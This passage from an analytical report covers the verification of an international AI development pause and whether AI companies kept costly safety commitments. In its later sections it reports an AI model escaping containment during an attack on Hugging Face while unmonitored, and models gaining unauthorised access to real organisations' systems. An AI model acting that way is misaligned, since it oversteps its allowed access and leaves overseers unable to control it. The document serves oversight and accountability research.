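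The window shrinks only if the secret programme's computing capacity grows. A country can increase that capacity by diverting declared data centres, but it has to get past the inspectors there. It can't easily add to a hidden stock of chips if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is feasible because so few firms can make advanced chips. If they are right, the window for a programme that relies on hidden chips might hardly shrink.

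Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Those 60 months are more than three times as long as Gan's baseline agreement could last, so the pause would need cheaper monitoring, slower computing growth or some other improvement in the terms.

### When the threat to resume racing is credible

All of this assumes that a country restarts its programme when it discovers a breakout. By then the money for monitoring is gone and the agreement has failed, so the threat is credible only if restarting is better than waiting. In the example it is, since restarting brings 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the risk of catastrophe when one country or both advance, $Z$ the value of control, $\chi$ the country's share of it in a race, $Y$ the value of survival, and $c-d$ the extra cost of developing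 rather than pausing. The general condition is

$$(1-p_2)\,\chi Z > (c-d) + (p_2-p_1)\,Y$$

The left-hand side, here 1.2, is the control the country can expect to recover. The right-hand side, here 0.8, is the extra cost plus the added danger to everything else the country values.

If racing is dangerous enough, the threat to race stops being credible. With the other values unchanged, a country prefers waiting once the risk in a two-country race exceeds about 53%. Gan's simulated race carries a risk of 80%. When he uses the simulated risks in the game, the leader would at first rather let the follower break out than race it, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

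If the leader's full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, restarting is credible from the first day. But the countries then gain so little from pausing that they would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring were half the price.

Governments may also hesitate for political reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In Gan's example, such reluctance could make an agreement unworkable. If a country acted on only half of its findings, monitoring would need a 64% chance of finding a breakout in time, instead of 32%, and would cost each side 2.3, more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. On the first day of the pause, an agreement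 can work only if a country is expected to act on at least 65% of its findings.

### Larger fines and willingness to join

In Gan's game the only penalty for a breakout is the race that follows. A fine could deter violations with less monitoring, but a country that might be fined by mistake may prefer not to join.

By month 24, the baseline agreement has already failed. If the countries pay for 0.03 findings a month, each pays 0.81 and they have a 16% chance of finding a breakout in time. A breakout is then worth 2.85 on average, compared with 2.5 for complying, so the fine has to make up the difference. The table also includes a chance that inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant country, and assumes that a false accusation leads to the fine but not to a race.

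| Chance of a false accusation | Smallest fine that deters a breakout | Largest fine at which a country still joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | No limit |
| 5% | 3.3 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 12% | 9.2 | 5.8 |

If inspectors never made mistakes, a fine of 2.2 would extend the agreement past month 18.9. As mistakes become more common, deterring violators requires a larger fine, but honest countries will accept only a smaller one. Once the chance of a false accusation exceeds about 10.5%, no fine is both large enough to deter violators and small enough for honest countries to accept. Better detection avoids this conflict because it deters violators without penalising countries that comply.

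A fine of 3.3 is also more than the total payoff from a successful breakout. No court could make a major power pay that much afterward, so each country would have to post a bond in advance, which would be another reason not to join.

### When openness endangers security

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think this cost is typically negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. They argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections can reveal too much.

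In their model, one state may arm itself, and the other offers it a better settlement of their disputes in return for restraint. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that monitoring mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

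If inspections revealed only violations, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would notice cheating at once and respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would have lost nothing by signing. But when inspections also reveal military weaknesses, detecting cheating may require more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

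The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based American and Soviet missiles, illustrate the trade-off. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles covered by the treaty were smaller and moved on mobile launchers, so both sides needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed access to nearly any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials later decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

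In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. The United States knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under these rules, but judged the monitoring good enough. Relations were also improving, so the new inspection rules may not fully explain the agreement.

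Inspectors at an AI data centre could learn about training methods or how model weights are secured. Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centres for hidden rooms that might hold undeclared chips, which would mean showing a rival much of the building. In Gan's model, the follower catches up faster when it learns more from the leader, so leaks of the leader's methods would shorten the response window. Halving the speed at which knowledge spreads lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. More intrusive monitoring could therefore find violations sooner but leave less time to respond.

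Lost secrets can also be counted as part of the price of monitoring. If they raised Gan's price of 27 per unit by more than 20, the countries couldn't reach an agreement even at the start of the pause. If a device like the missile sensor could confirm that a cluster wasn't training a stronger model and reveal nothing else, it would avoid most of this added cost.

### What the dates depend on

Gan says that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, and that his dates depend on the inputs. The dates are sensitive to those inputs. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, deterrence would require a 44% chance of discovery instead of 32%, and the agreement would hold only until about month 12.

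The example also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, an accused country would deny the violation, and the other country might spend part of the response window investigating.

Even when both bounds are met, the countries may race. If one expects the other to break out, pausing is worth about 0.73 to it at the start of the pause, allowing for the chance that it detects the breakout in time and restarts. Advancing is worth 1.0. So there is a second equilibrium in which both sign, pay for monitoring and then secretly advance. The model shows when an agreement could work, but it gives no reason to think the countries would settle on the better equilibrium. It also treats each review date separately, so it leaves out how expecting the agreement to collapse before the next review might change what a country does at the current one.

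Another assumption is that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the final stage of development first, in month 39.6. A breakout by the follower is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower can use it to attack or coerce the leader.

Closer rivals have less time to find a violation. A follower six months behind but with as much computing as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. No agreement could start at the baseline price, but at half that price one would last about five months by Gan's formula. If the two countries are level, either can take the lead at once by cheating, so the time available to find a violation depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. The agreement can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive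 lead equals 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can't hold at all if six months is enough.

### Measurements that would settle the question

The most important unknown is how many findings a month a given budget buys. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs each country 0.86 in Gan's example, slightly more than an entire development programme. Supporters of Plan A expect monitoring to be far cheaper. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put the cost at single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware and perhaps 0.1% to 1% extra on each new data centre. Nobody has shown that this would buy enough findings, but if it did, the price would hardly limit the agreement.

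Another blind trial, with hidden training runs or chips and a fixed inspection budget, could measure how often inspectors find violations in time. If they found three hidden projects out of three within the response window, one could be 95% confident that they had at least a 37% chance of finding a similar project, above the 32% that Gan's example requires. The trials would need repeating, because hidden projects may become harder to spot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a project with newer chips would draw less power for the same work.

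Governments also need to know how many chips are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could reduce the remainder to around a million, or about 5%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites a more optimistic AI Futures Project estimate that investigators could locate all but 1.5%. Even a small remainder could matter, because in Gan's calibration the follower's own research is equivalent to using only 1.7% of the leader's computing. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared projects, but during a full pause the declared projects would stop. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about its modelling of covert projects.

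The length of the response window also needs measuring. Gan infers the follower's 81% dependence on the leader's advances from an assumed lag and catch-up time. Researchers could estimate this dependence by recording how long developers with different amounts of computing take to match a rival's model, and how much they copy. Governments could time drills to see how quickly they would act on a finding, since each of the first two months of delay shortens the baseline agreement by about four months. Each side would still have to judge for itself how much a rival government values strategic control, because these measurements would not show it.

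## Have commitments held when they became costly?

Developers made most of their safety promises when keeping them required little sacrifice. Anthropic published the first company safety policy of its kind in September 2023, and GovAI counted 11 other companies that had followed by March 2026. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models had so far been safe to deploy because of their own limitations. Several promises have since come to require more sacrifice, and the companies' own documents record much of what happened to those promises.

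### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic publicly committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. But only Anthropic could judge whether a model had reached a threshold that required stronger safeguards.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes what keeping the promise would require. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting deployment so much that the effect would be similar.

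Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. It now recommends that level of security to the whole industry but doesn't promise to provide it alone. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delays in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

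- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

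Neither condition holds if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a developer has most reason to race.

Anthropic mainly argues that overall risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the least careful firms would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Karnofsky concludes that a lone pause on such evidence would look like a false alarm.

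Critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear". Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable for gaining support from a promise it didn't keep.

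Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. According to GovAI, the 2023 version had an escape clause that applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. thezvi points out that even this broader clause only let Anthropic follow a rival past a threshold, whereas Anthropic may now go first.

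The rewrite looks like time inconsistency, since Anthropic withdrew the promise when keeping it was about to become costly. Karnofsky says the promise was a mistake from the start, and that he would have proposed a much less ambitious one had he known how hard it would be to change. The timing fits both explanations. Later changes add a little evidence. Anthropic (2026) records that version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Anthropic has therefore tightened its rules as well as loosened them, but this change costs it far less than a pause would.

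GovAI's analysts came to prefer the new policy because they would rather have an honest account of a company's limits than a promise it won't keep. They already thought a pause was unlikely. If other well-informed readers agreed, the pledge had little value as a commitment even before Anthropic dropped it, though it had clearly persuaded some people.

### Rules that changed before they applied

Besides the pledge to pause, Anthropic changed other rules around the time they would have applied. The table uses the company's own records, except for the change to the last threshold, which is described by GovAI. ASL-3 is the set of safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 against theft of its models and against novices using them to make chemical or biological weapons.

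| Original rule | When it mattered | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Its latest tests were three days late | Interval extended to six months, October 2024 | Rushed tests are worse tests |
| Define the tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one | ASL-3 safeguards began in May 2025 | Dropped, 31 March 2025 | Capabilities don't fall naturally into levels |
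| Protect weights against all but the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders | ASL-3 safeguards began in May 2025 | All state-compromised and other sophisticated insiders excluded, 14 May 2025 | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are the likelier danger |
| Explain how it has mitigated misalignment risks once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | On 10 February 2026 it said this was increasingly hard to rule out | Replaced by a much higher threshold, 24 February 2026 | Fixed thresholds are too ambiguous |

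Each reason is plausible by itself. In the last case, Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, although it judged that the model hadn't crossed the old threshold. So it did at least some of the work the rule would have required. But all four changes made the rules easier to meet. A count of broken promises would miss the last three, because Anthropic changed those rules before it could break them.

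The changes were public, though not equally easy to find. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company decided not to keep the second rule, but the summary of the same update on the version-history page mentions only the new commitment that replaced it. Careful readers disagree about when the pledge to pause ended. *Silent Revision* found that the explicit wording disappeared in October 2024, although Anthropic's changelog for that update says the company was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. GovAI dates the end to February 2026. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, its ninth version in less than three years.

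### A costly promise that held

Anthropic kept its promise to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards against weapons-related requests. It activated them before it was sure that any model had crossed the threshold requiring them, and version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy still commits it to protections at least as strong, whatever its competitors do. Keeping the promise took substantial resources. The early classifiers needed extra computing, and Karnofsky describes work across many departments on false alarms, customers' requests for exemptions and partners who sell the models on other platforms. He believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models this hard to misuse without something like the policy.

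Outsiders can check these safeguards by sending test requests. They can't easily check how well Anthropic protects its weights from its own staff, and Anthropic narrowed that part of ASL-3 in the month the safeguards began. This is what we would expect if companies are more likely to keep promises that outsiders can check. But it is only one comparison, and the two safeguards also differed in difficulty. Karnofsky thinks stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights was unrealistic in the time available.

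He concludes instead that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Version 3.0 therefore adds a public roadmap of goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as hard commitments, and he expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep staff working towards them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of these goals, to launch several security research projects and to complete an internal report, but meeting them is little evidence of what it would do if a goal required delaying a model.

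### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's).

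Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a change that made testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary. The clause has one advantage over a promise without exceptions, which is that OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause, so outsiders can watch for the announcement. But OpenAI decides whether the other conditions are met, and a rival's safeguards are hard to see from outside.

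If several developers adopt the same clause, those more careful than the laxest firm may relax their requirements, but only to a level above that firm's. The clause therefore prevents a race all the way to the bottom among developers who follow it, but it lets a single firm outside the arrangement set the level for everyone. The third condition could prevent this if OpenAI applied it strictly, but a firm that relaxes its safeguards can always argue that it adds little risk when others are already taking the same risk. GovAI saw a similar temptation in Anthropic's old escape clause.

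### Disputed breaches

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and possible breaches of them. Gallagher, writing for the group, describes three disputes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

| Company | Promise | What happened | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misalignment for models with high cyber capability | In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first such model, with measures that it conceded might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant only for models that can also act autonomously for long periods |
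| Google | New safety tests after a material improvement in performance | An updated mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google published no new safety tests | The earlier tests still applied, and further tests had confirmed that it was safe |
| xAI | No release of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding |

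Keeping these promises would have meant delaying a release or doing more work before it. In their replies, the companies don't deny the central facts, but each argues that its promise didn't cover the case.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with high cyber capability. The requirement doesn't mention autonomy, but the description of the risk beside it does, which gives some support to OpenAI's reading that the requirement depends on long-range autonomy. However, OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Its reading therefore makes the requirement very hard to enforce, because the company can't reliably test whether a model meets the condition.

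Google's explanation became harder to accept a week later, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher thinks this suggests that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along. A later xAI model scored 49% on MASK, just under the limit, which is also suspicious, but a single score is not enough to show that anyone adjusted the result.

Outsiders noticed all three cases because the companies had published test scores or safety reports. The Midas Project would have had less to find at a company that published less, so the number of known disputes is a poor way to rank companies. Gallagher reports no penalty in any of the three cases.

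New laws may not change this much, because developers have started to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's main policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that its main policy can focus on the most serious risks rather than on every legal duty. OpenAI similarly covers its regulatory obligations in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and includes practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework. A regulator can punish a developer for breaking its legal framework, but the developer's more demanding promises may be in the voluntary one.

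### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached its Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have such capabilities.

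OpenAI had already begun to hold back work because of the attack on Hugging Face. Right after the attack, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload before allowing it to resume. On 18 August it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the delay to its largest planned run. It said many Astra workloads were still on hold until they met a new security standard, while those that already met it could go ahead.

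It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise. The company had found only preliminary evidence of a Critical capability, and the promised halt was to last only until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its new security standard may have satisfied that condition, but the August statement doesn't say that the company was applying the halt rule, or that the new standard was the one its framework called for. This was the first time the rule had mattered, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

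OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the attack and the evidence about Astra. The attack gave OpenAI strong reasons of its own to stop, since its agents could attack again. The pause therefore shows that a developer will accept delays when the danger is immediate and public, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would stop because of a written threshold alone.

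Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of the pause. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers are the only costly restraint considered here that clearly followed from an earlier promise, and the only one customers can test. METR's later agreement to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could make a future pause easier to confirm, but it covers only part of the company's work.

### When the customer objects to the constraint

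In the approval game, the approver wants the constraint, whereas the US Department of Defense opposed Anthropic's limits on military use of its models in their 2026 dispute. A developer that keeps a limit its customer dislikes may lose the sale, and its reputation with that customer gives it no reason to keep the limit. Its other customers, its staff and the public may still reward it for doing so.

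thezvi gives Anthropic credit for standing up for its beliefs in this confrontation, even for readers who consider its choices unwise. He has more hope for companies that take a stand now than for promises to take one later. A present refusal does avoid time inconsistency, because the company is already paying the cost when it makes its position known. But it leaves open what the company will do at the next negotiation.

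Here the customer knows exactly which limits it faces, so a developer can't drop one it wants removed without the customer knowing. But the developer could loosen the limits in a private contract without telling anyone else. A public dispute is therefore better evidence about the constraints being disputed than about any that the two sides settled privately.

### What the record leaves out

The known cases are a poor sample because they leave out removals that nobody noticed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so the gap wasn't necessarily a broken promise. But outsiders might never have learned of the gap without the attack.

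A company can also miss what its own systems are doing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These were containment failures rather than deliberate removals of safety constraints, but finding either would require the same logs and searches.

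Missing evidence could make developers look better or worse than they are. Let $b$ be the true share of costly promises that developers broke, $s$ the chance that a breach becomes public and $k$ the chance that a kept promise does. The share of known cases that are breaches is then

$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s+(1-b)\,k}$$

For example, suppose 50 promises have become costly and developers broke 20 of them, or 40%.

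| Chance that a breach becomes public | Chance that a kept promise becomes public | Known breaches | Known kept promises | Apparent breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 4 | 15 | 21% |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 3 | 77% |

Companies announce expensive acts of restraint and have little reason to announce removals, as in the first row. Watchdogs and journalists look for breaches and seldom report that a company kept its promise, as in the last row. Nobody knows which of these reporting biases is larger, so the cases in this section can't support an estimate of how often developers keep their word. They are more useful for showing how promises fail. Where written policies failed, developers had mostly amended them or interpreted them narrowly rather than openly refusing to follow them.

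Random checks would correct much of the bias. An auditor could list all of a developer's promises, pick some at random and examine the evidence for each. If 30 checks found no breach, the auditor could be 95% confident that the developer was breaking fewer than about 10% of its promises. If each check had only a 50% chance of detecting a breach that had occurred, that figure would rise to about 19%. The auditor would have to use the promises as they stood at the start of the audit period, because otherwise a developer could pass by amending them before the check.

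Comparing separate lists of breaches could help estimate how many remain undetected. Suppose a watchdog finds ten removals, staff confidentially report eight, and four appear on both lists. The watchdog has found half of the removals that staff reported. If the two sources are independent, it has probably found about half of all removals, which puts the total at about 20. The lists contain 14 different cases, so about six would be unknown. The true total would be higher if both sources tended to notice the same conspicuous cases, and the method can't count removals that neither source could detect.

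Anthropic already collects some of this information. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it gives its board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible noncompliance, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The policy doesn't require it to publish the updates or the review, and the review covers procedures rather than results. Publishing the number of reports, and how many proved correct, would reveal few secrets.

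Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record each important decision, and the name of the person responsible, before acting on it. Companies would then publish how many decisions staff challenged, how many changed as a result and how many the company stopped. The researchers also want independent observers to watch a test of the company's power to stop a system, unless the company has already used that power. Such records would include warnings that managers overruled and projects that never became public, which current histories leave out. They would still miss the removal of a safeguard if nobody treated it as a decision, such as when an engineer switches off a slow monitor for an afternoon. Finding those removals would require automatic logs that show when each safeguard was running and that the developer couldn't alter afterwards.
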